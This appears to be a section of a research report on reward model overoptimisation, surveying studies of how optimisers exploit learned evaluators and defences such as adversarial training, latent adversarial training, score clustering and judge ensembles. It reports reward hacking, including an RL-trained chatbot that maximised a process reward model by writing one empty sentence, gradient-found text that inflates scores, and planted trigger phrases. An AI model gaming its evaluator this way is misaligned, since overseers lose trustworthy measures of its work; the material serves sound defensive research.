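The top scores are for the evaluator without the blind spot. This flaw would barely change the result of an ordinary accuracy test, because it affects only one answer in 1,000, but it determines nearly every choice when the evaluator selects from 10,000 answers.

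### How far can optimisation go before quality falls?

Gao and colleagues call the fall in quality *overoptimisation*, and they measured it systematically. Having people rate enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on this "gold" model's choices. They then optimised a chatbot's answers against the small models, either by choosing the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot itself to produce higher-scoring answers. The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

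They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence*, which grows as the probabilities of different answers move away from those of the original chatbot. For the best of n answers it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for 100 answers and 10 for 60,000. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score followed

d (α − β d) for the best of n answers

d (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

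α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly the errors reduce it. The first formula peaks at d = α / (2β), where the gold score is α² / (4β). Halving β therefore doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the reward models got larger. The researchers chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

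Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They also compared two sizes of chatbot. The larger one gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same divergence, so the decline seems to depend more on the evaluator than on the chatbot.

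These were GPT-3 models, and the gold standard was also a reward model, so the experiment couldn't detect errors that both reward models shared. Some training methods use human comparisons to adjust the chatbot directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the chatbot's answers, fits the reinforcement learning formula for these methods too. A quadratic function of d fitted about equally well, so the exact form is uncertain. Removing the separate reward model therefore doesn't avoid the problem. Correcting for answer length didn't avoid it either, and may have made it worse.

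Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that the average gain in quality can't exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term in the brackets has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, about 2pM of them relevant, and the comparisons give no information about any others. So the chatbot can't expect to do better than the best of those 2pM answers, however much divergence it is allowed.

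Once the amount of data limits the gain, doubling the gain requires about quadrupling the logarithm of the number of relevant answers, which means going from 1,000 answers to a trillion.

The researchers tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and three reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The rule explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in performance. The largest dataset had 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts. If comparisons for one prompt give no information about another, p is 1/1,000 and the second term is log 601, or about 6.4. On that assumption, a larger KL divergence brings no gain.

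The mathematical model leaves out the internal features that this report is about. It treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, so a comparison can't mislead the evaluator about answers it hasn't seen. A real reward model applies what it learned from some answers to others, which makes it useful but also lets one mistake affect many answers. The formula also gives only an upper limit on the gain, and doesn't predict how far quality will fall if optimisation continues.

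Even very large reward models have errors that a search can find. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trained a model to look for badly overrated answers and found them in three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. The trained model made four attempts per prompt, while two older methods had low success rates even with 50 attempts. The weaknesses differed from one reward model to the next.

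### Three levels of pressure on process reward models

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, usually in mathematics, instead of the answer as a whole. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested such models under increasing pressure: edits fixed in advance, a search that uses the reward model's gradient, and reinforcement learning. They used two versions of a Skywork model, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 7 billion. The Skywork models estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, and the score after the last step is the overall score. The Qwen model looks for the first mistake, and the lowest step score is the overall score. Both scales run from 0 to 1.

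The researchers first edited solutions, making some changes that should affect the score and some that shouldn't. The table gives the average change in score for the two larger models.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Question's numbers changed, solution unchanged | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
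| Solution paired with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

By this measure, style barely affects either model's scores. The procedure probably understates the effect a little, because the researchers manually checked only the pairs with large score changes and removed those with confounding factors. Both models missed many logical errors, though not the same ones. The results for mismatched questions are hard to interpret. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalises them and Qwen mostly doesn't, but the averages suggest that Qwen penalises them more.

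The researchers used a gradient search to look for extra text that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They then tested the text on eight solutions from the following year's competition. The attack worked well only on the smallest model, the small Skywork, whose average score on these rose from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model's average rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's fell from 0.29 to 0.25. This doesn't show that the other two are robust, because the attack lowered Qwen's score even on the solutions used in the search, from 0.66 to 0.44. A better search could at least have found text that left that score unchanged.

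The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a small chatbot on AIME problems, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. With Qwen's model, the score reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, while the share of correct answers fell to zero. The chatbot had learned to write a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, and then to stop. Qwen's developers had trained the evaluator to find mistakes, and that sentence contains none, so the high score was roughly consistent with its training. But judging a solution involves more than finding mistakes.

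With the small Skywork model, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4 per cent. To find out how much of the gain came from style, the researchers rephrased the trained chatbot's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, removing 43 per cent of the gain. The other 57 per cent doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, because the solutions were still almost always wrong.

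The low accuracy alone doesn't show that the reward was the problem. The chatbot had only 1.5 billion parameters and may not have been able to learn to solve AIME problems with any reward. Training a second chatbot with a reward for correct final answers would have shown how much improvement was possible.

In the audit by Zang and colleagues, reward models that lost more confidence after edits also produced worse chatbots when training used edited prompts. But Qwen's process reward model was hardly sensitive to style, and training against it still failed completely. An evaluator can therefore be stable under rewording and still be unsafe to optimise against, if it lacks a criterion that matters. Sensitivity to wording does seem to have been part of the problem for the small Skywork model, although the researchers ran the style tests only on its larger version.

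### Go programs and unusual positions

Programs for the board game Go have the same weakness, even though they are superhuman in ordinary play. A strong program combines a network that suggests moves and rates positions with a search that looks ahead. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) added one or two stones to positions, in places where they don't affect the outcome. With two stones, the attack succeeded over 90 per cent of the time against the networks without search. In one example, the program KataGo switched its preferred move although nothing relevant had changed.

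Looking ahead helped, but the attack still succeeded over 58 per cent of the time against programs that ran 50 simulated continuations before each move. Search combines the ratings of many later positions, which should cancel out some random errors. But the added stones are present in all of those positions, so the errors they cause may well be in the same direction.

Also in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed that an opponent can reach misleading positions through legal play alone. They trained a program against a fixed copy of KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. It won mainly by letting KataGo build a large circular group of stones, whose safety KataGo misjudges. The attacking program was poor at Go in general, and amateurs could beat it.

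In 2024, several of the same researchers tested three defences: training on hand-made positions of this kind, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. KataGo's errors, which hardly mattered in normal games, thus mattered a great deal against an opponent trained to find them.

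### Is a slightly wrong value worthless?

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have long disagreed about what would happen if a very capable AI system acted on slightly wrong values. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a future not shaped by human values in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It might find the best experience and repeat it forever. He claims that more than one change to our values could be this disastrous, not that every change would be.

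People often cite this argument for the broader claim that any small error in a value becomes a disaster under strong optimisation. Yudkowsky's examples are narrower, because in each of them a whole dimension of value is missing. Suppose that a good life needs both comfort and novelty, that its value is the hours of one multiplied by the hours of the other, and that there are 10 hours to divide. The best split is 5 and 5, with a value of 25. An agent that gives comfort slightly too much weight, by maximising

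comfort^1.1 × novelty^0.9

chooses 5.5 hours of comfort and 4.5 of novelty, which still has a value of 24.75. An agent that ignores novelty spends all 10 hours on comfort, and the value is zero. Qwen's process reward model failed in much the same way, because it penalised mistakes but didn't require progress.

Random errors needn't be disastrous either, if they are small for every possible option. If an evaluator never overrates or underrates anything by more than ε, the option it rates highest is at most 2ε worse than the best one, however many options there are. The chosen option scores at least as high as the best one, and errors can raise the chosen option's score by at most ε and lower the best option's score by at most ε.

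*On the fragility of values* similarly argues that an agent maximising the right values plus an unrelated one would still produce a good world, given an assumption about the relative scale of the two. The post concludes that values are fairly robust once fully specified, and that the fragile part is defining them.

Tests on ordinary inputs can't establish such a limit, because they measure how often an evaluator is wrong, or how wrong it is on average. The evaluator with the blind spot would do well on them. Showing that a learned evaluator fails under strong optimisation therefore requires the premise that it makes large errors on some of the options the optimiser can reach. The experiments on reward models and Go programs make this premise plausible for current networks.

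### Must an agent look for high ratings?

Some alignment researchers accept that learned evaluators have such errors but deny that an AI system must encounter them. They distinguish an agent that wants high ratings from one that wants what the ratings are meant to measure. A pupil who only wants high marks has a reason to look for mistakes in the teacher's marking, but one who wants to understand mathematics doesn't, even if the marks helped to form that wish. Similarly, training with an evaluator changes how an agent makes decisions but doesn't necessarily make high ratings its goal.

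On this view, values are influences on decisions. Someone who likes sweets has many habits and inclinations connected with them, and would still like sweets after losing a few of those habits. The person has no single formula for the exact worth of every imaginable plan, so their judgment doesn't have to withstand a search through all of them. They think of a few plans and compare them. A bad mood may lead them to choose the wrong one of three research projects, but such errors are usually modest because nobody selected the projects to exploit flaws in their judgment.

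A capable agent might also protect itself by avoiding lines of thought that it predicts would trick it. An agent that wants to make diamonds has a reason to avoid a line of thought that would only make it believe it had made some, whereas an agent that wants only a high rating has a reason to pursue it.

Critics reply that this moves the difficulty to an earlier stage. A useful AI system must produce plans that are far better than random ones, so something has selected them strongly. Even if the agent considers only three plans, it matters how it came up with them. The training meant to give it the right values can also go wrong. If the trainers mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward it, the agent may come to value pictures of diamonds. It would then pursue them with all its skill, without any wish to deceive an evaluator. It doesn't help that a value survives the loss of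 a few habits, because this agent has learned a different value.

They also doubt that the two kinds of agent are so distinct. An agent that makes diamonds might find a cheaper process that leaves slight impurities, and it must then decide whether the result still counts as diamond. If it keeps looking for savings, it is in effect testing the limits of its own concept of diamond, much as an optimiser tests an evaluator. Defenders of the distinction answer that the agent may find errors in its concept by accident but doesn't look for them.

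Another objection is that an evaluator only has to be right about the plans its agent can find, not about every possible plan. It could also check the reasoning behind a plan, and its developers could improve it as the agent becomes more capable. Those who want to avoid optimising an agent against an evaluator doubt that any learned evaluator would keep up, and see little sense in building one system to fool another and then working to prevent it. The Go results give their doubt some support, since each defence failed against a new attacker. But the results aren't conclusive, because the attackers could practise against a fixed program as often as they liked.

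### What each side has to assume

The argument from fragility requires that something selects strongly for high ratings and has access to options that the evaluator badly overrates. If either condition fails, the damage is limited. An agent that makes few comparisons encounters large errors only as often as they ordinarily occur, and an optimiser loses at most 2ε if the evaluator's error is at most ε on every option available to it.

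Selection for an evaluator's errors doesn't require a wish to deceive. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, nobody instructed the chatbots to look for errors. Reinforcement learning strengthened whatever raised the score, and an empty solution raised it. Choosing the highest-rated of 10,000 answers has a similar effect, even if each answer is an honest attempt. The distinction between an agent that wants high ratings and one that wants good results therefore offers no protection during training, because the training procedure does the selecting.

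An optimiser's access to the evaluator's blind spots depends on the setup. Someone who picks the best of four answers will rarely see one that exploits a rare blind spot, while a long training run may make such answers common. A limit on the KL divergence restricts this access only roughly, because Gao and colleagues note that a very small, well-aimed change to a chatbot can alter its behaviour substantially. An optimiser that can only write text can't exploit a sensitive direction such as w unless some text moves the activation along it.

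The opposing view also rests on two assumptions. The first is that training gives the agent values close enough to the intended ones, even though the evaluator used in training makes mistakes. The second is that the agent can then recognise and avoid plans that would mislead it. The experiments described here give some reason to doubt the first assumption, at least when training relies on a single evaluator and runs for a long time. They provide little evidence about the second, because they measured what the trained systems produced and not what those systems were trying to achieve.

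## What makes an evaluator less sensitive, and at what cost?

Optimising against an evaluator tends to expose its errors, so developers have a reason to find and correct them first. They can add the errors to the training data, train the network to withstand changes to its activations, make the final score coarser, or average several evaluations. (SAE corrections, a penalty on paraphrases and steering a judge back towards its unbiased mark, all described earlier, are further options.)

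### Adding the evaluator's own mistakes to its training data

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* turns the overrated answers that its attack finds into new training data. The attack uses a second reward model to recognise them. With R₁ for the score of the reward model under attack and R₂ for the score of the other one, reinforcement learning trains a chatbot to maximise

R₁ − λR₂

while keeping R₁ above the average for an ordinary chatbot's answers to the same prompt. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so the search mainly favours answers that the second model scores very low. It found that the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model could give a high score to an answer that only repeated the prompt, and that the largest model could do so for text without punctuation.

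The researchers pair each overrated answer with an ordinary one that scored above average and label the ordinary one as better. Nobody checks these labels. The researchers assume that an answer is probably bad if two reward models disagree strongly about it. In an experiment with a gold reward model, disagreement correlated with lower quality among the attack's answers (−0.70), but hardly at all among ordinary answers (−0.05).

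The researchers added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Chatbots trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. In the experiment with the gold reward model, however, their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was delaying the decline.

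The average RewardBench score rose from 83.3 to 84.0, though scores fell slightly on Chat (97.2 to 96.1) and Safety (85.4 to 85.1). The procedure took 672 hours of processor time instead of 224. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting chatbots worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar.

The failed third attack is weak evidence of general robustness, because a different search might have succeeded, as one did against the defended Go programs. The attack also can't find answers that both reward models overrate. The longer chatbot training is better evidence because it puts a different kind of pressure on the evaluator.

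Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, need only the reward model they want to correct. Their method, REFORM, writes an answer token by token. A chatbot trained on human preferences proposes likely next tokens, and REFORM picks the one that gives the unfinished answer the lowest score, with a second term in the selection rule to keep the text fluent. The result should be a good answer with a low score. To produce bad answers with high scores, REFORM uses a chatbot trained on reversed preferences and picks the highest-scoring tokens.

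They applied this to the 5 per cent of training pairs that the reward model already ranked most confidently, because earlier work suggested that such pairs influence training most. They kept the rewritten answers that reversed the ranking, added them to the training data with the intended labels and trained a new model.

The test used four kinds of edit that the search had not been designed to produce: padding, capital letters, repeated harmful phrases and misspelt harmful words. On average, the new reward model lost less accuracy under these edits than the old one, though it did slightly worse with capitals. The published version, *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026), reports an average improvement of 35 to 45 per cent across models including Mistral-7B and Qwen-14B.

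In the earlier version, accuracy on unedited pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 per cent on Anthropic's HH dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 per cent on BeaverTails, a similar dataset. Each test had 512 pairs, so the drops are about three and nine pairs, which could be due to chance. A greater risk is that choosing tokens for their low score makes a good answer worse. Training would then teach the reward model to prefer flawed answers, and nobody relabelled those answers to prevent this.

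### Does the protection extend to other edits?

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter reward model to resist different kinds of change, then attacked each version in several ways. The attacks edited a worse answer until it outscored the better one, taking up to 512 steps and trying up to 256 variants at each step.

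The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and, in brackets, the average number of steps, with a failed attack counted as 512. Simple edits are typing errors and repeated, deleted or swapped words. Gradient swaps use the network's gradient to choose new tokens, while plausible swaps use words that a language model suggests. The last column gives the average accuracy on two tests with unedited answers.

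| Trained against | Simple edits | Gradient swaps | Plausible swaps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3 (98) | 95.3 (94) | 99.3 (49) | 63.3 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 (128) | 94.0 (118) | 98.7 (61) | 62.7 |
| Changes to token vectors | 89.0 (148) | 92.7 (123) | 98.0 (66) | 63.3 |
| Simple edits | 67.0 (256) | 88.0 (176) | 96.0 (71) | 63.0 |
| Several kinds combined | 62.7 (276) | 64.7 (272) | 97.0 (83) | 62.9 |

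The combined training covered simple edits, gradient swaps, changes to token vectors and inserted sentences, and it cut the success of the first two by about a third. Plausible swaps, which it didn't cover, still succeeded 97 per cent of the time, although they needed more steps. The researchers counted every reversal as a success, but some of these reversals may not be errors, because dozens of plausible word changes could repair whatever made the answer worse.

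Training on paraphrases, the remedy Wu and colleagues proposed, gave little protection against any of these attacks. The success rates are high partly because the attacks had a large budget, so the number of steps is more informative.

The combined training lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, and it also helped when Tamber and colleagues used a larger version of the reward model to train chatbots. An LLM judge preferred these chatbots' answers in 46 per cent of comparisons and those from ordinary training in 39 to 43 per cent; the rest were ties. The chatbots also stayed closer to the original model.

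### Training against changes to the activations

The token vectors in that experiment are the network's internal representation of the text before the first layer. *Latent adversarial training* applies the same idea to deeper layers. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into a part f, up to a chosen layer, and a part g, which computes the output from there. With θ for all the weights and L for the training loss, they solve

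min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ], with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

For each input xᵢ with correct output yᵢ, an inner search looks for the change δᵢ to the activations, of length at most ε, that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss with that change applied.

In a reward model, L would be the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(m), where m is the margin in favour of the answer that people chose. Suppose that only the chosen answer's last activation may move, just before a linear head. The worst change points against w and lowers the margin by ε‖w‖, so training minimises

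−log σ(m − ε‖w‖)

In the earlier invented example, with a margin of 1, a head of length 0.5 and ε = 1, the network trains as if the margin were only 0.5. It can reduce the loss by increasing the distance to a flip, m / ‖w‖. But it can also reduce the loss by making all its activations longer, which leaves that distance unchanged as a share of their norm. Setting ε as a share of the norm would prevent this. Casper and colleagues say the size of the change is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

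Their experiment closest to an evaluator used a text classifier that rates whether a passage describes someone being injured. They perturbed layer 3 of 24 and tested the classifier on passages that people had written to fool it. They compared methods by plotting performance on these passages against performance on ordinary ones and measuring the area under the best trade-offs. Latent training improved this area by only 1.1 per cent more than training on changes to the token vectors did. For an image classifier, the equivalent figure was 68 per cent.

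The method can also do harm. In a chat model with planted trigger phrases, some settings strengthened the model's response to those phrases, although ordinary fine-tuning with random changes to the activations sometimes did so too. Casper and colleagues wanted robustness to unforeseen inputs, so they didn't measure how far the activations had to move to change the classifier's output.

Reward models and LLM judges don't seem to have had this training at deeper layers. The version for chat models would also work mathematically for a judge. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a setup that uses 16 gradient steps to find changes of length up to 6 at the token vectors and at layers 8, 16 and 24. The training loss is the loss on a harmless reply minus the loss on a harmful one. If the losses are negative log-probabilities, this difference is the negative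 of the margin between the replies, and a judge's answers "A" and "B" could replace the two replies.

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) trains a model to keep disagreeing with undesirable statements about personality while changes to its activations push it to agree. A judge trained to keep one reply in that way would be useless, because the correct reply depends on the answers it compares. Training a judge would instead require many pairs in which small differences in the text reverse the correct verdict.

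Another method tries to preserve the activations that the reward model inherits from a language model. Developers usually replace the language model's output layer with a new head that has random weights, and training with such a head can distort what the network has already learned. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the old output layer alongside the new head and train both:

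loss = (1 − α) × reward loss + α × text loss

The simplest text loss falls as the network gives the chosen answers a higher probability. Yang and colleagues derive such a loss from a min-max problem in which the reward model minimises its loss while a chatbot is optimised to get high scores from it. The text loss replaces the chatbot's optimisation, so training doesn't need a chatbot.

With 400,000 training comparisons, the method raised a small reward model's accuracy on data similar to its training data from 72.1 to 73.2 per cent. Accuracy on HHH-Alignment, which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness with different kinds of question from the training data, rose from 73.4 to 79.8 per cent. With a tenth of the training comparisons, accuracy on HHH-Alignment rose from 70.3 to 78.7 per cent. The method didn't reduce accuracy in these tests, but they measure how accurate the reward model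 is on new data, not whether small edits change its verdicts.

### Making the score coarser

A reward model can rank every good answer above every bad one and still score equally good answers differently. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this oversensitivity. In one example, a Skywork model scored answers to a request for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, a question with several correct answers. It gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both had won a title. Jack Sock, who had not, got −18.8, slightly more than Farah. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to prefer some correct answers to others for no good reason.

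They analyse the problem with a simple model in which quality comes in whole-number classes and

score = s × quality class + constant + noise

Here s is the step between neighbouring classes. The noise is equally likely to take any value between −s/2 and s/2, so it is too small to reverse the order of two classes. The user sets a tolerance e, as a share of s, and treats gaps between scores below that tolerance as ties.

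The difference between two noise values, divided by s, has a triangular distribution from −1 to 1 with its peak at 0. For answers from neighbouring classes, the gap is 1 plus this scaled difference. The gap is too small to count only if the scaled difference is below e − 1, which has probability e²/2, so the evaluator tells the answers apart with probability 1 − e²/2. Two equally good answers look different if the scaled difference is above e or below −e, which has probability (1 − e)².

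| Tolerance e | Neighbouring classes told apart | Equally good answers wrongly separated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.250 |
| 2/3 | 0.778 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.000 |

No tolerance gives perfect results in both columns. Rounding the scores can in this model, if the cut-offs lie exactly halfway between the classes. But a cut-off through the middle of a class separates half of all pairs whose members are equally good, more than a tolerance of 0.5 does. Rounding also means that a tiny change in a score near a cut-off can move the reward by a whole step. In real reward models, the noise can exceed half a step, as the scores of Farah and Sock suggest.

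In practice, nobody knows where the classes lie. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate how uncertain each score is by running the reward model four times, each time randomly switching off 2 per cent of its internal units. They treat each score as a bell curve and calculate the probability that two scores differ by less than a chosen amount Δ. Answers form a cluster if this probability is high enough for every pair of them, and each answer's reward is its cluster's rank.

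The random runs measure how much the score varies under random changes inside the network. Random changes can have far less effect than deliberate ones of the same size, as the earlier comparison with the direction w showed, so the method may underestimate how easily an optimiser could change the score.

The choice of Δ matters a great deal. The researchers used 13 hand-written prompts to set it at 10 points for the Skywork models, which is more than the average margins Nadaf measured in a Skywork model. If the scales are comparable, a Δ this large would group together many answers that RewardBench treats as different in quality.

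They tested four reward models on questions with several equally good answers. They counted two scores as tied if the gap between them was less than 10 per cent of the spread of scores. The table shows percentages before and after clustering. One of the models, GRM, is from Yang and colleagues.

| Reward model | Equally good answers tied | Correct answer above wrong one, by pair | All correct answers above all wrong ones, by prompt |
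|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 99.0 → 74.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 88.2 → 67.7 |
| GRM | 41.4 → 78.5 | 97.0 → 82.6 | 83.3 → 35.3 |
| ArmoRM | 35.4 → 56.0 | 93.3 → 85.4 | 68.6 → 36.3 |

Viswanathan and colleagues emphasise that the average of the first two measures rose for every model. The last column shows a much larger loss, because a model fails a prompt if it ties even one correct answer with a wrong one. Before clustering, GRM tied equally good answers about as often as the Skywork models did, so there is no sign that preserving the hidden states had made it less oversensitive, although the models differ in many other ways.

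The effect on training may matter more than these percentages. In one experiment, the researchers built a reward model from data in which 80 per cent of the pairs rewarded following instructions and 20 per cent rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". As training continued, a chatbot trained on the raw scores hedged more and followed instructions less well. A chatbot trained on clustered scores hedged less and kept most of its ability to follow instructions.

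They then trained chatbots with the four existing reward models and compared raw and clustered scores on three tests, with two strengths of KL penalty. Clustering improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, which is weak evidence with only three runs each. They report no significant losses, but with Skywork V2, clustering lowered the average mathematics score from 50.1 to 47.8 under the weak penalty and from 51.6 to 33.4 under the strong one, where one run failed badly. With GRM and the weak penalty, clustering raised the score from 39.5 to 45.9. The chatbot had scored 47.2 before this training, so clustering reduced the loss from training but did not produce a better chatbot. Clustering also slowed training by about 15 per cent.

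### Averaging and shared errors

Averaging leaves the evaluator unchanged and tries to cancel its errors. If k scores have errors with the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

The second term shrinks as k grows, but the first does not change. With ρ = 0.5, averaging four scores reduces the typical error by 21 per cent, and averaging infinitely many reduces it by only 29 per cent.

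Averaging over both answer orders works unusually well because the errors can have opposite signs. In the earlier model of position flips, the margins were q + p and q − p, so averaging them cancels the order effect p and leaves q. Averaging requires a second run, and it can't correct errors in q, as the judges' poor results on LLMBar's adversarial pairs showed.

Averaging an evaluator's scores over paraphrases of an answer should cancel some of the effect of particular words. But if the evaluator favours long or confident answers, and every paraphrase is equally long and confident, the error remains.

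Several different judges might seem more independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

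and adding judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for equally accurate judges with positively correlated errors.

Kohli's panel was right on 72.0 per cent of the items, hardly more than its best member (71.8 per cent). On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the first dataset, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost because the judges' errors were not independent.

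These results may overstate the problem, because a third of the items came from those people disagreed on most. When people are almost evenly split, all nine judges may share a reasonable minority view. Choosing the best judge also requires knowing the correct answers, and the average judge was right on only 67.5 per cent of the items, so a panel can still be useful to someone who doesn't know which judge to trust. On RewardBench, the nine judges were again equivalent to about two independent votes.

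Ensembles of reward models also help only partly. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, averaging three separately trained models raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 73.4 to 76.8 per cent, a smaller gain than they got from preserving the hidden states. Viswanathan and colleagues saw no gain from averaging four runs of one model with different units switched off, probably because all four runs used the same learned weights. According to *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, earlier studies found that ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it. An optimiser can still find answers that every member overrates.

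### The cost in missed differences

A remedy needs one test on new kinds of change and another on real differences in quality.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* tested its corrected model against only its own attack, although the chatbot training provides some independent evidence. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tested its SAE corrections on the same kinds of edit it had used to develop them. Wu, Tamber, Casper, Pathmanathan and their colleagues all tested their methods on some changes that were not used in training. Yang and Viswanathan tested their methods on new data and in chatbot training, but not against edited answers.

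Viswanathan and colleagues measured the loss of real distinctions most directly. Most of the other studies report accuracy on unedited pairs, which can miss this loss because many of those pairs differ in several obvious ways. RewardBench's reasoning questions are a stricter test because they include nearly identical programs. Adding overrated answers to the training data raised the reasoning score from 89.4 to 90.7, and the score on the subtle comparisons in Chat Hard from 61.2 to 64.0. Wu and colleagues' paraphrase penalty lowered both scores.

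This comparison is only suggestive, because the reward models and training data were different. A plausible reason for the difference in results is that an added pair trains the network to score the better of two answers higher, whereas the penalty only discourages it from scoring similar texts differently. A correct answer and a subtly wrong one are also similar texts, so the penalty may discourage the network from scoring them differently too.
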